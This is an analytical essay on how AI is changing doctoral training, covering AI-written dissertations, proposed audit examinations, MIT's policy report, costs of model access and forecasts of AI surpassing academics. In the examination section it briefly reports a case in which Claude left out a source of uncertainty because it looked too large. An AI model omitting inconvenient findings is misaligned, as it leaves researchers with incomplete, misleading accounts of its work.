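These experiments apply only partly to doctoral work. They tested people soon after a few short sessions, on material with known answers. A doctoral student works on one subject for years and has time to go back and learn what she skipped. She also needs abilities that neither experiment measured, such as knowing when to give up on an approach. The debugging result probably transfers best, because auditing an agent's code, as a doctoral student might, is a similar task. The hint group also matters for policy, because if the loss depends on how people use the tool, Rakhlin's attempt to separate kinds of work makes more sense than a ban.

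Departments could test this directly by randomly assigning new students to do the derivations in their first project either by hand or with an agent. Two years later, both groups would try to find the errors in the same paper. The test would need many departments, since a single one may admit only twenty students a year.

Changes in the first year may be harder to measure than exam scores. *Random Walking with AI*, written by a student who had just finished a first year of graduate study, reports that any leading model could have solved 95% of the problem sets in theoretical statistics. The student suspects that the cohort spent much less time in discussion as a result. Students stuck on the same problem explain their ideas to one another, which gives them practice in defending choices.

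### AI writing in dissertations

In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) looked for AI-generated text in the dissertations of about 226,000 people, nearly everyone who completed a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an American university between 2019 and May 2026. They found AI writing in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026.

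The researchers ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on the abstracts, using free credits and a discount from the company. They also ran it on a random sample of complete dissertations and confirmed that AI writing in the abstract is a good guide to AI writing in the rest. The best evidence for the detector's accuracy is that it found no AI writing from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT for a dissertation. The detector therefore seldom mistakes human prose for AI prose, unless students have since begun to write like the models they read. It may miss AI text that a student has heavily edited, so the true share is probably higher than 29%.

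*使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures for earlier years as 1.7% in 2023 and 18.8% in 2025. In mathematics and computer science, the share was 36%. The detector classified about nine in ten of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, so most of these students did more than correct their grammar. AI use was more common among students from countries where English isn't the main language and among students at lower-ranked programs.

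Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Even if every disclosure came from a dissertation with detectable AI writing, only about one in six dissertations with such writing would have disclosed AI use.

The amount of AI-written text is an imperfect measure of how much work a student delegates to AI. She may do every calculation by hand and have a model write the abstract, or write every word herself about an analysis that an agent carried out. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 83 students in professional graduate programs, 79 of whom used AI for their theses. Of these users, 79% had it draft or rewrite text, but 89% used it to organize earlier literature, 62% to develop research questions or claims, and 61% to analyse data. The survey is small and did not focus on doctoral students, but it suggests that a text detector misses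 much of what students delegate.

Gross and colleagues still have a good reason to care about the writing, because authors have to state their ideas precisely and often discover while doing so that a step doesn't follow. Schwartz now does all his research with AI but has gone back to writing his own papers, partly because it helps him think.

The study also linked graduates to their LinkedIn profiles. Within the same program and cohort, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Among graduates who had been undergraduates in the United States, those with AI writing were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry, according to 李. The association was weaker for those who had been undergraduates elsewhere.

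Daniel Gross himself suggests that students who plan to leave academia may use AI more because nobody will judge them by their dissertations. This alone could produce the result, even if AI writing pushed nobody out. Suppose that 1,000 students want academic careers and 1,000 don't. AI writes the abstracts of 25% of the first group and 35% of the second, and has no effect on anyone's career. If 80% of the first group and 12% of the second take academic jobs, then about 40% of the students with AI-written abstracts do so, compared with 48% of the others.

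| | With AI writing | Without AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted an academic career | 250 | 750 |
| Did not want one | 350 | 650 |
| Took an academic job | 242 of 600 (40%) | 678 of 1,400 (48%) |

Students with AI writing are 17% less likely to enter academia, although the writing made no difference to any of them. Comparing students within a program doesn't remove the problem, because classmates also differ in what they want. Their careers are also very short so far, since the first of these dissertations date from 2023. The study is strong evidence that students delegate writing on a large scale and rarely report it, but it doesn't show whether they became worse researchers.

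### Students who leave and advisers who stop taking them

Some students may lose interest in formative work because they doubt they will ever use it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, so opinion may have become more pessimistic since.

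Even if worried people were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 54%. The survey also measures expectations, and people often stay in careers they expected to leave. But someone who expects to leave has less reason to spend a month on a derivation that an agent can do in an hour.

Advisers face a similar calculation. *When Speed Becomes the Enemy of Knowledge* (2026) discusses a piece in Science in which the researcher Ariel Rosenfeld explains why he may "hire" AI instead of a graduate student. He regards students as invaluable in the long run, but "their value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns". An adviser with a three-year grant gets little from a student who becomes productive in the fourth year, and after graduation most of the benefit goes to the student's next employer. Each adviser can therefore have good reasons to train fewer students, even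 if all of them would regret the result.

The blog's author, who knows Rosenfeld, agrees with his diagnosis but thinks he is wrong about where it leads. Schwartz's estimates offer some support for this view. Schwartz thinks the paper would have taken him three to five months alone without AI, and one to two years with a student. So on a project like this, advisers who took on a student were already giving up time to train someone.

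The astrophysicist David Hogg would say this is how it should be. *The machines are fine* reports his view that a group should take on a student because she will benefit from the work, not because the group needs the result. The essay points out that no policy depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. The argument is weaker in medicine, where patients may suffer if a treatment is delayed so that a student can practise.

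In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) objects to the idea that society should divide its resources for mathematics according to who or what produces the most truths. He defines mathematics as a human practice, but a funder who mainly wants theorems doesn't have to accept that definition.

Fernandez del Castillo (2026), a doctoral student in biophysics, gives a more practical reply to Schwartz's advice that students should look into experimental science. In *How (Not) to Meet the AI Moment*, he notes that very few people could check Claude's particle physics as well as Schwartz did. AI hasn't made Fernandez del Castillo himself any more able to contribute to quantum field theory than he was in 2021. If nobody trains new theorists, fewer people will soon be able to check such work.

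This reply would fail if models learned to check their own work reliably, and Fernandez del Castillo accepts that the gap may close. But departments have to decide whether to keep admitting students before they know if it will. A student who starts now will take about six years to finish, so a university that stopped admitting students and turned out to be wrong couldn't quickly make up the shortage.

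The students themselves also face a risk. Koberda reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might no longer exist in recognizable form. The supply of doctoral students could also shrink before they reach graduate school. Lepore (2026), in *Artificial Education*, cites a finding by MIT's committee that some instructors were considering replacing undergraduate research assistants with AI. Many future doctoral students first try research in that job.

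### Courses and examinations

Departments that keep admitting students have to decide what to ask of them. Two papers from September 2026, both about mathematics only, contain proposals that would have students practice the four skills Rakhlin names in the interview (formulating problems, auditing model outputs, reproducing results and defending choices). *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) covers a program from the first course to the defense. Koberda concentrates on the thesis.

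Koberda proposes that students work in two modes. In independent mode they work without AI, because the aim is to develop or test an ability that AI would otherwise supply. In augmented mode they may use AI as aggressively as they like. He attaches no moral value to working without AI, and he doesn't claim to know which tasks belong in which mode. He expects that working this out will take evidence and years of collective experience.

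Glickenstein's changes to courses are small and easy to make. After proving a theorem, students say where they used each assumption, and find a counterexample to the theorem with one assumption removed. They turn an informal claim into a precise statement. In an "AI proof audit", they ask a model for a proof, mark the unjustified steps, and replace them with valid arguments. For longer projects, they add an appendix that states what they used AI for, what they checked and what they rejected.

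Rakhlin would keep the written qualifying exam free of AI but devote 20% to 30% of it to tasks that test judgment, such as diagnosing a flawed proof or repairing a theorem that lacks an assumption. The rest would stay as it is. For oral exams, he suggests questions such as why a definition is the right one and what the student would try next if her approach failed.

| Skill | In courses | In examinations | In the thesis and defense |
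|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating problems | Make an informal claim precise | Repair a false theorem | Explain how the problem arose and what should follow |
| Auditing model outputs | AI proof audit | Find the first false step in a proof | State what machines did and how the student checked it |
| Reproducing results | Replace unjustified steps | Prove standard theorems without AI | Reconstruct part of an argument on the spot |
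| Defending choices | Explain what she accepted from AI and what she rejected | Justify a definition or an assumption | Compare alternative approaches |

The proposals carry over least well to Rakhlin's other fields where they involve reproducing results. A mathematician can reconstruct an argument at a blackboard, but a student of machine learning or statistics would have to rerun code, collect new data or repeat a training run, and there is no time for that in an examination. Departments in those fields could require every student to replicate one published result before starting her own project. This would teach her how the method behaves and give the field a replication.

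Formulating problems is also only partly covered. Finding a question worth three years of work takes much longer than the hour it takes to repair a false theorem. In Schwartz's department, students don't usually choose their own direction until the third year. If agents shorten the second-year project, students could start choosing earlier but with less experience, so advisers should expect more bad choices and allow time for them.

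### The thesis and its defense

Koberda thinks a new theorem can no longer be the main reason a thesis earns a degree. A thesis would still need a substantial contribution, but the student would also explain where the problem and the ideas came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from the result, and which tasks she gave to machines. Requiring an account of failures is clever because it gives students a reason to record the work that tends to stay hidden when agents do it.

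A model can write all of these chapters too. Glickenstein, following Corbin and colleagues, distinguishes reforms that tell students what they may do and rely on them to comply from reforms that change the assessment itself. Most existing policies are of the first kind. The University of Georgia, for example, treats AI use in a dissertation as unauthorized unless the student's committee has approved it, and requires students to disclose approved use. Few of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use, so such rules are evidently not enough on their own. Gross and colleagues also found few universities whose policies explicitly address dissertation research.

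Koberda and Glickenstein both turn to the defense, where a student has to answer questions in person. At many American universities the defense is close to a formality, because advisers rarely let a student reach it unless they expect her to pass. Koberda wants the questions after the presentation to count for much more. Examiners might change an assumption and ask what fails, or ask for part of a proof without notes. Glickenstein would allow a mathematical claim in the dissertation only if the student can defend it independently. Applied literally, this standard would exclude a theorem whose only proof is a million lines of Lean, even though the theorem is almost certainly true. A committee could let her cite such a result, as she would cite another mathematician's, without counting it as her own achievement.

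If the defense is serious, some students will fail, and it is cruel to discover in the sixth year that someone can't explain her own work. Regular oral examinations from the second year on would catch the problem while there is still time to fix it.

They would also demand more of examiners, whose patience is limited. In July 2025 an academic announced in *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* that they would no longer serve on committees for students who used generative AI for their writing. The academic has limited time to train students and considers reading and editing AI-generated text a poor use of it. If many colleagues did the same, students who use AI openly would struggle to find a committee, and those who use it secretly would have another reason to hide it. Examiners could instead ask for a shorter thesis and use the time they save to question the student.

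### An examination in which students audit AI

A department could hold an audit examination at the end of the second year. In an invented example, each candidate gets six short proofs, three of which contain a serious error, and has three hours to audit them without AI. The candidate then talks with two examiners for half an hour.

One of the proofs might concern a claim close to one of Glickenstein's sample questions. Take a sequence of continuous functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, defined between 0 and 1 and never negative. At every point x the values fₙ(x) shrink towards 0 as n grows, and the areas under the curves shrink towards 0 as well. The claim is that the maximum heights of the curves must also shrink towards 0. The proof runs as follows:

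1. Choose any small number ε.
2. For each x there is a number N(x) such that fₙ(x) is below ε whenever n is greater than N(x).
3. Let N be the largest of the numbers N(x).
4. Whenever n is greater than N, the whole curve lies below ε, so its maximum does too.

The error is in step 3. There are infinitely many points x, and the numbers N(x) may have no largest value.

A good candidate would then produce a counterexample. Let fₙ be a triangular spike of height 1 that starts at 0, peaks at 1/n and ends at 2/n. Its area is 1/n, which shrinks to 0. For any x greater than 0, fₙ(x) is 0 once n is greater than 2/x, and fₙ(0) is always 0, but the spike's height is 1 for every n.

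Next she repairs the claim by adding the assumption that the functions never increase as n grows. The new claim is known as Dini's theorem, and she proves it. In the conversation, the examiners ask why she chose that assumption and what the condition on the areas now adds. It adds nothing, because the areas must shrink if the heights do. The question requires her to check a proof, state a better claim, prove a known result and defend a choice.

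In an applied program, the candidate could get data, code and a report instead. The errors could come from real cases, such as one in which Claude left out a source of uncertainty because it looked too large.

This takes a moderate amount of time, about eight working days a year for twenty candidates. The conversations take 20 hours of examiners' time, marking might take another 20, and preparing six new proofs perhaps 24. A department can't save much time by reusing the proofs, since students will pass them on.

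Including sound proofs is essential. If every proof had an error, candidates would know to keep looking until they found one, whereas someone reading an agent's output doesn't know whether there is an error to find. Candidates should also lose marks for rejecting a sound proof, so that the test doesn't reward excessive suspicion. Even so, someone guessing "sound" or "flawed" at random would get at least five of the six right about 11% of the time, so most of the marks should go to explanations and repairs.

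Fluent speakers have an advantage in the conversation, as they do in a hiring interview. Koberda points out that personality and disability can also affect performance, and wants other evidence considered alongside any oral exam.

The errors themselves are a bigger weakness. A leading model of December 2026 would be very unlikely to make the mistake in step 3, so an examiner would have to insert it. Mistakes that models still make are likely to be longer and better hidden. Schwartz has decades of experience, but he didn't notice at first that the central formula of his paper was wrong, and then he needed hours to confirm the error. When he had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, he found a few cases in which all three had missed terms. A three-hour exam can't include errors like these, so passing it shows only that a candidate can find short ones.

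An exam also can't test whether she would look for an error nobody has warned her about. By 22 December, Schwartz had a draft with professional formatting, plausible equations and plots that matched his expectations, and he found the problems because he read it.

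## What universities could build: rules, computing and access to models

In the last of his three questions, Koperniak asked Rakhlin what MIT and other universities should build now. Part of the need follows from the training Rakhlin recommends, because students can't learn to audit the output of models unless they have models to use and know when they may use them. A committee at MIT spent five months on these practical matters earlier in 2026.

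### What the MIT committee found

In January 2026, MIT's chancellor, provost and faculty chair asked the committee to assess how people at the institute use AI, identify innovations in teaching and assessment, and propose a policy on AI use. Its 18 members included undergraduates, doctoral students, library and teaching staff, and professors from every school. One was Ankur Moitra, Rakhlin's predecessor as director of the Statistics and Data Science Center. The committee held listening sessions and drew on three surveys, including one on AI use and attitudes in spring 2026. MIT published its report in August.

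The committee concluded that AI can produce credible answers to almost any undergraduate written assignment, including proofs and code. Fewer students were coming to office hours or joining online discussions, and members heard anecdotally that fewer study groups were meeting in person. AI is a likely cause, but the committee notes that campus life had not fully recovered from the pandemic. The committee wants MIT to start tracking AI use and campus engagement, possibly through a survey every two years, though several generations of models can come out in that time.

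Instructors and students had come to trust each other less. Instructors said policing AI use harmed their relationships with students. Students were afraid of false accusations, and they resented instructors who restricted AI while using it themselves for slides, feedback or grading. The committee therefore recommends that instructors disclose their own use too.

It advises against relying on AI detectors, which often miss partial use, such as an AI-edited section, and may mistake the prose of non-native speakers for AI text. Even a small error rate adds up. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, that its errors are independent, and that a student submits 40 essays over a degree. The chance of at least one false flag is

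1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

or one in three. A study of 226,000 dissertations can tolerate such errors, because they barely change the total, but each false flag in a course may lead to an accusation. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't accept a detector's output alone as sufficient evidence.

Many instructors have responded by giving more weight to in-class exams. The committee is concerned that this gives students less reason to work hard on long problem sets and projects. It also worries about what employers can infer from an MIT degree. They have taken it as evidence that a graduate can solve difficult problems that need long thought, which a two-hour exam can't test. Hiring committees have the same difficulty with polished papers. The committee prefers oral exams, portfolios, and assignments followed by a conversation, and asks whether MIT should limit class sizes to make room for them. Giving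 each student in a class of 300 a twenty-minute oral exam takes 100 hours.

It also opposes capping the number of top grades, because a cap would increase the temptation to cut corners with AI. As a thought experiment, members discussed abolishing grades, which would remove many of the incentives to cheat.

The main recommendations for the institution are:

- a permanent committee on AI and education, with an AI lead in each school or department
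- a team of specialists and paid fellows, including graduate students, to help instructors redesign their courses
- a fund for pilot projects, including courses that are deliberately free of AI
- more staffed rooms for group work and supervised assessment
- quicker approval of curriculum experiments, followed by thorough evaluation
- a statement in every thesis about how the student used AI

The thesis statement matters most for Rakhlin's argument. The committee also wants all MIT researchers to treat AI as a tool directed by a person who is responsible for verifying its output. This covers part of what Rakhlin means by intellectual responsibility, though he also wants researchers to answer for their choices. The committee excluded AI's effect on research itself from its scope, so the report is little help to a department that wants to change how it hires or promotes.

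### One policy or many

The committee was asked to propose a single policy but did not, arguing that any uniform rule would be too permissive for some people and too restrictive for others. In its view, a poetry seminar, a course on mathematical proof and an architectural design lab need different rules. So do a first-year student who is still learning the basics and a doctoral student who uses AI to speed up a literature review in a field she knows well.

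MIT instructors and departments would choose from a menu of AI policies. The report's sample policies allow unrestricted use, allow AI only as a support tool, require its use or prohibit it. Every course would have to post its policy and a reason tied to what students are supposed to learn. The committee considers departments the natural place to coordinate these policies, because students experience a major as one progression.

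Cutts (2026), in *Five takeaways from the MIT report on AI in higher ed*, describes the report as closer to a manifesto on the purpose of a university than to a policy. That fairly describes much of the text, but the menu and the required reasons would still change what students find in a syllabus. MIT's president, Kornbluth, has adopted part of this approach. In *AI and education* (2026), she wants every class to have a policy suited to its purpose and says the institute is developing guidance and pilot funding centrally.

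Local discretion also lets an instructor change a rule between semesters when a new model comes out, whereas a university-wide policy may take most of a year to draft. And different rules let a university compare results. For example, the committee suggests offering demanding "AI Light" and "AI Heavy" versions of some classes. The comparison would be misleading if stronger students preferred one version, so it would work best if the university randomly assigned students who had no preference.

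The case for central guidance is strongest in research. In *Universities are failing this AI moment*, Blekhman (2026) describes a panel he took part in for new biology faculty at the University of Chicago. Some labs there used AI for nearly everything, including drafting papers, while others banned it completely. He found good arguments for each position but believes that leaving the decision entirely to individual labs won't work, and says MIT seems to agree. The committee agrees that the institution has to provide guidance, but it designed its menu mainly for courses. A student who dislikes a course's policy can often take another course, but a doctoral student depends on her adviser for funding and letters of recommendation, and may lose a year or more by changing labs.

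Suppose two students in the same department have advisers with opposite rules. After five years, one has nine papers and the other has three, and both apply for the same job. A hiring committee that doesn't know the rules they worked under will misjudge at least one of them. A department could prevent some of these mistakes by requiring every lab to write down its policy and show it to students before they join. In the interview, Rakhlin asks for the same openness about credit.

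The University of Chicago is also an example of a rule that applies to more than one course but not to the whole university. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) reports that the social-sciences part of Chicago's core curriculum went "analog" in fall 2026, with paper texts and device-free discussions, in the same season that free access to Claude arrived. In a memo, Jenny Trinitapoli, the divisional master, reports a strong consensus that these courses are best understood as a setting without AI, and argues that they should first teach students to read, write and think without depending on it. The ban also applies to instructors, who have to write their own syllabi and may use AI grading only to test it against human grading. This avoids the double standard that MIT's students complained about. There are exceptions for approved experiments, for work with data and code, and for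 students with disabilities.

Whether the university or individual instructors should set a rule depends on who would be harmed by a bad decision. Wrongly banning AI from one problem set does harm that mostly stays within the course and is easy to undo, but a lab that uploads patient records to a service that keeps them harms the patients and the whole university. Central rules therefore make most sense for confidential data, evidence in disciplinary cases, and disclosure in theses, which people elsewhere rely on. Instructors can judge better than a central office whether a student should do a particular derivation by hand.

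### Unequal access to models

Rules that allow AI favour people who can pay for it. Commercial subscriptions cost as much as $200 a month in June 2026, according to the committee, and some researchers reportedly spent thousands of dollars more on pay-per-use access. Some students can therefore have a leading model finish a large course project overnight while their classmates work with weaker ones.

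MIT's Parley platform gives everyone at the institute access to commercial and open-weight models from several developers, with up to $30 of free credit per user each month. Since the summer of 2026, users have also been able to connect it to coding tools. The committee supports the platform but heard that the credit was too low for some users. Several groups still paid for commercial subscriptions, because companies in effect subsidize heavy use under those plans, while Parley charges for each token. The same work can therefore cost more when a university buys access centrally than when a student buys a subscription.

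The committee also urges MIT not to commit to a single company. Free access makes such a commitment tempting, but a department that builds its courses around one company's tools is in a weak position if the company later starts charging. A platform like Parley lets the department switch to another model.

The main options for a university differ in cost, capability and confidentiality:

| Option | Cost | Capability | Confidentiality |
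|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial subscriptions | Up to about $200 a month each | Best public models | Depends on the company's terms and the user's settings |
| University platform such as Parley | Payment for each use | Best public models and others | University can set terms, but may be able to read requests |
| Open-weight models on campus | Hardware and staff, even when idle | Some months behind | Data stay on campus |
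| Shared cooperative | Members split hardware and staff | Some months behind | Data stay with the cooperative |
| National academic consortium | Depends on whether it buys, runs or trains models | Ranges from the best public models to much weaker ones | Members can negotiate or set the terms |
| National AI Research Resource | Public money and donated computing | Varies with the award | Depends on which site hosts the work |

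### What heavy use would cost

An AI company gives some idea of how much computing researchers might use if they had few limits. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. For 100 academics working 250 days a year, the same rate would cost

100 × $2,400 × 250 = $60 million a year

The median OpenAI researcher's AI use in one day costs as much as a $200 subscription does in a year. Spread over an eight-hour day, that use would exhaust Parley's monthly credit in six minutes.

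| Level of use | One person for a year | 100 people for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Parley's free credit, fully used | $360 | $36,000 |
| $200 monthly subscription | $2,400 | $240,000 |
| OpenAI's median researcher | $600,000 | $60 million |

The $60 million is a high-end comparison, not a budget. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and running a model for its staff probably costs it much less. Its researchers also work on AI itself, where agents can run experiments all day, whereas a statistician who spends the morning with hospital staff uses very little computing. And many academic tasks don't need the most expensive model. But the figure is not a strict maximum, because half of OpenAI's researchers use at least as much as the median, and one attempt at a famous theorem can cost millions of dollars.

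In an invented budget for the same 100 academics, 80 have a $200 monthly subscription, for a total of $192,000 a year. Fifteen each spend $2,000 a month on pay-per-use access, for $360,000. Five each spend $500 a day running many agents, 250 days a year, for $625,000. The total is about $1.2 million, or 2% of the upper comparison, and more than half of it goes to five people. If the university gave everyone an equal share, each would get about $980 a month, which is far more than most of the 80 need and less than a tenth of what the five need. It would do better to give everyone a modest allowance and let people apply for more, as astronomers apply for telescope time.

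Access also affects credit, so a committee comparing two candidates should know whether one had $100,000 worth of agents and the other had $30 a month. It may be useful to include the cost of computing in the statement of what a researcher contributed.

The committee also suggests that Parley show users an estimate of each model's environmental impact. The estimates would be rough because companies keep much of the relevant data private, but they could still lead someone to choose a smaller model for a simple task.

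### Who can see the questions

A researcher who asks a model for help with an unfinished proof reveals her idea to whoever runs the model. The committee notes that commercial services often record conversations for training by default, although most plans let users turn this off. The Navier–Stokes dispute shows why mathematicians care about this. OpenAI couldn't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge had helped to improve its models.

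A university can negotiate a contract that forbids training on its users' data. This is much better than relying on thousands of people to find the right setting, but the university can't quickly verify that the company complies.

A university platform also creates a new risk, because the university may be able to read what people type. In theory, MIT's computing staff can see every request to Parley and every reply. Some students ask AI about their health or relationships, and a doctoral student may ask how to deal with a difficult adviser. But instructors might learn a lot from seeing how students used AI on an assignment. The committee suggests anonymizing records or clearly labelling assignments whose records instructors will see. It leaves open how long MIT should keep the records and what staff should do if someone appears to be in danger.

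Open-weight models offer stronger protection because a university can run them on its own computers and send nothing to the developer. A department could use them for patient records and manuscripts under review, and commercial models for everything else. This division works less well in mathematics, where a researcher may need the best model for the idea she most wants to keep secret.

### How far behind open-weight models are

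In the latest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

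Three months can make a large difference in theoretical work, as Loh found between February and May 2026, but an older model may do just as well for summarizing articles or cleaning data. *An inference cooperative for academic AI* argues that open-weight models will suffice for the vast majority of student and research uses. That is plausible because most requests are routine, but the few that need the best model may include the most valuable ones. Raschka's estimate also covers only public models, and AI companies have stronger unreleased ones.

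Where answers can be checked quickly, a university can run an open-weight model on every task, test the results and pass only the failures to a closed model. Suppose the open-weight model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks at a tenth of the price of a closed model that solves 90%. If the tests are reliable, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, or 40% of the cost of using the closed model for every task, and the combined system still solves at least 90% of the tasks. The method doesn't work in fields without such tests, because the university can't tell which tasks to pass on.

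Open-weight models also make results easier to reproduce. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, and then nobody can repeat an analysis that depended on it. A university that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version ten years later.

The disadvantage is that the largest open-weight models need very large clusters of graphics cards, which the university pays for even when nobody uses them. If a cluster costs $2 million a year to own and run, the same money would buy about 830 subscriptions at $200 a month. A small university would need a strong reason, such as confidential medical data, to choose the cluster.

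### Sharing the cost between universities

*An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposes that universities share this burden. The cooperative would provide the computing and the interface for running finished models, and would leave training, which is far more expensive, to others. Free software for running models already exists. The cooperative could use Chinese models without sending any data to the companies that made them.

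Sharing also leaves less hardware idle. For example, if ten universities each need 100 graphics cards at peak times but only 20 on average, buying separately would require 1,000 cards, with 80% idle on average. If their peaks come at different enough times that 400 cards can meet the combined demand, they can buy 400 together and use half of them on average. The saving would be smaller in practice, because their semesters end at about the same time and their researchers face the same conference deadlines.

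Besides running models, a national academic consortium could bargain with AI companies over prices and confidentiality, much as groups of libraries bargain with publishers over journals. It could also train its own models, as Swiss universities have done. If it published the training data, researchers could search it for the source of an idea that a model presented as new, which is impossible with most commercial models.

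But training a competitive model would be extremely difficult. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* says universities lack computing power, data, and the right balance of researchers and software engineers. It cites reports that Meta offered some leading AI researchers packages of $100 million or more. If fifty universities each paid $2 million a year, they would have $100 million a year, about as much as one of those packages. A consortium with that budget would get more from bargaining and from running other developers' models than from trying to train a competitive model itself.

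The United States has started building a public alternative, the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024, through which researchers apply for computing time and other resources from government agencies and companies. The announcement of an operations center in September 2026 was a step towards a lasting service. The federal task force that planned the resource estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The annual share, about $433 million, would pay for about 720 researchers at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, which is very few for a whole country.

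Public computing is therefore better suited to selected projects than to everyday help. A machine learning group can plan a large training run months ahead and wait for a decision on its application, but a student who wants to check a lemma this afternoon needs an account that already works.

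## Whether AI will surpass academics, and what human research is then for

How much universities should change depends partly on how capable AI becomes. In the interview with Koperniak, Rakhlin advises universities to prepare for AI that will soon be "smarter than all of us in many, perhaps most, aspects of our intellectual work". He adds that they should not assume abstraction, judgment or problem formulation will remain beyond AI.

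Rakhlin gives no date or probability for this premise, and "many" aspects is a much weaker claim than "most". AI can already prove precisely stated theorems, write code and survey a literature faster than nearly any academic, so on a generous reading of "many", the premise is close to true in December 2026. "Most" would also have to include work such as choosing a research direction, advising a student or deciding whether a dataset can answer a question, and there is no quick way to test whether any of these has been done well.

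One could test the premise that AI will surpass academics by giving each of 100 tasks from academics' working diaries to an AI model and a tenured specialist, then having other specialists judge the results blind. The premise would hold if the judges preferred the model's work in more than half of the cases. But the result would depend heavily on the mix of tasks. If 60 of the 100 were proofs, calculations and code, the model could win without having good judgment.

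### Forecasts made in 2026

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

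This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently says the premise is decades from coming true, but it is weaker evidence for the premise itself. A program can check answers to FrontierMath problems, so on Rakhlin's account of verification we should expect especially fast progress there. Todd also looked at revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies were at $100 billion by July. That shows customers find the models useful, which they could do even if the models had poor research judgment. All the forecasts also cover the same 18 months, so a single unexpected burst of progress could explain most of the errors.

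The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast during that burst. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Rakhlin also uses mathematics as his example, so their views are not independent evidence, and both may be wrong if mathematics turns out to be a special case.

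The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Another reason for some caution is that the agents in Epoch AI's tests failed to match a human training method.

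Erdil thinks full automation is about as likely as not by 2040, and a doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 would get tenure in about 2041, so his estimate shouldn't reassure universities much. Full automation also goes well beyond Rakhlin's premise. AI could surpass academics in most of their work years before it could do all of it, so someone who accepts Erdil's dates can still follow Rakhlin's advice.

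### Planning for something that may not happen

A department can have good reason to prepare for AI surpassing academics even if it thinks that unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reforming its examinations and hiring criteria takes 1 unit of effort whether or not AI surpasses academics. If AI does, an unprepared department loses 10 units, for example because its graduates can't judge what AI produces, and a prepared one loses 4. If p is the probability that AI surpasses academics, the expected loss is 10p without preparation and 1 + 4p with it, so preparing is worthwhile when p is above 1/6, or about 17%.

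| Probability that the premise is true | Expected loss, unprepared | Expected loss, prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 4.2 |

Erdil's 20% is just high enough to meet the threshold, and it refers to something more extreme than the premise, so his probability for the premise should be at least 20%. The threshold is lower if some of the reforms are useful even if the premise is false. For example, a serious oral examination also catches students whose advisers did the thinking for them. If such benefits make up for half the effort, the threshold falls to about 8%.

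A university needs a much higher probability to justify steps it can't easily reverse. Suppose that halting doctoral admissions prevents 5 units of harm if AI surpasses academics, because fewer people train for careers that disappear, but causes 20 units of harm if it doesn't, because the field runs short of experts. If p is the probability that AI surpasses academics, halting admissions makes sense only if 5p is greater than 20(1 − p), so p must be above 80%.

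Even reversible preparation does harm if the premise is wrong. An assistant professor might spend three years building datasets because her department promised to reward them, then come up for tenure before a committee that has gone back to judging candidates by their theorems. Talented people may also leave. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, reports that one of the four new winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics, announced at a press conference a move from research to AI safety work at OpenAI. A department that tells its best applicants to expect AI to surpass them will probably lose some of them, whether or not the prediction is right.

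### Refusing AI

Some mathematicians would rather keep AI out of their field than adapt to it. *Math after AI*, an August 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, quotes Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". He wants mathematics departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some positions for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion.

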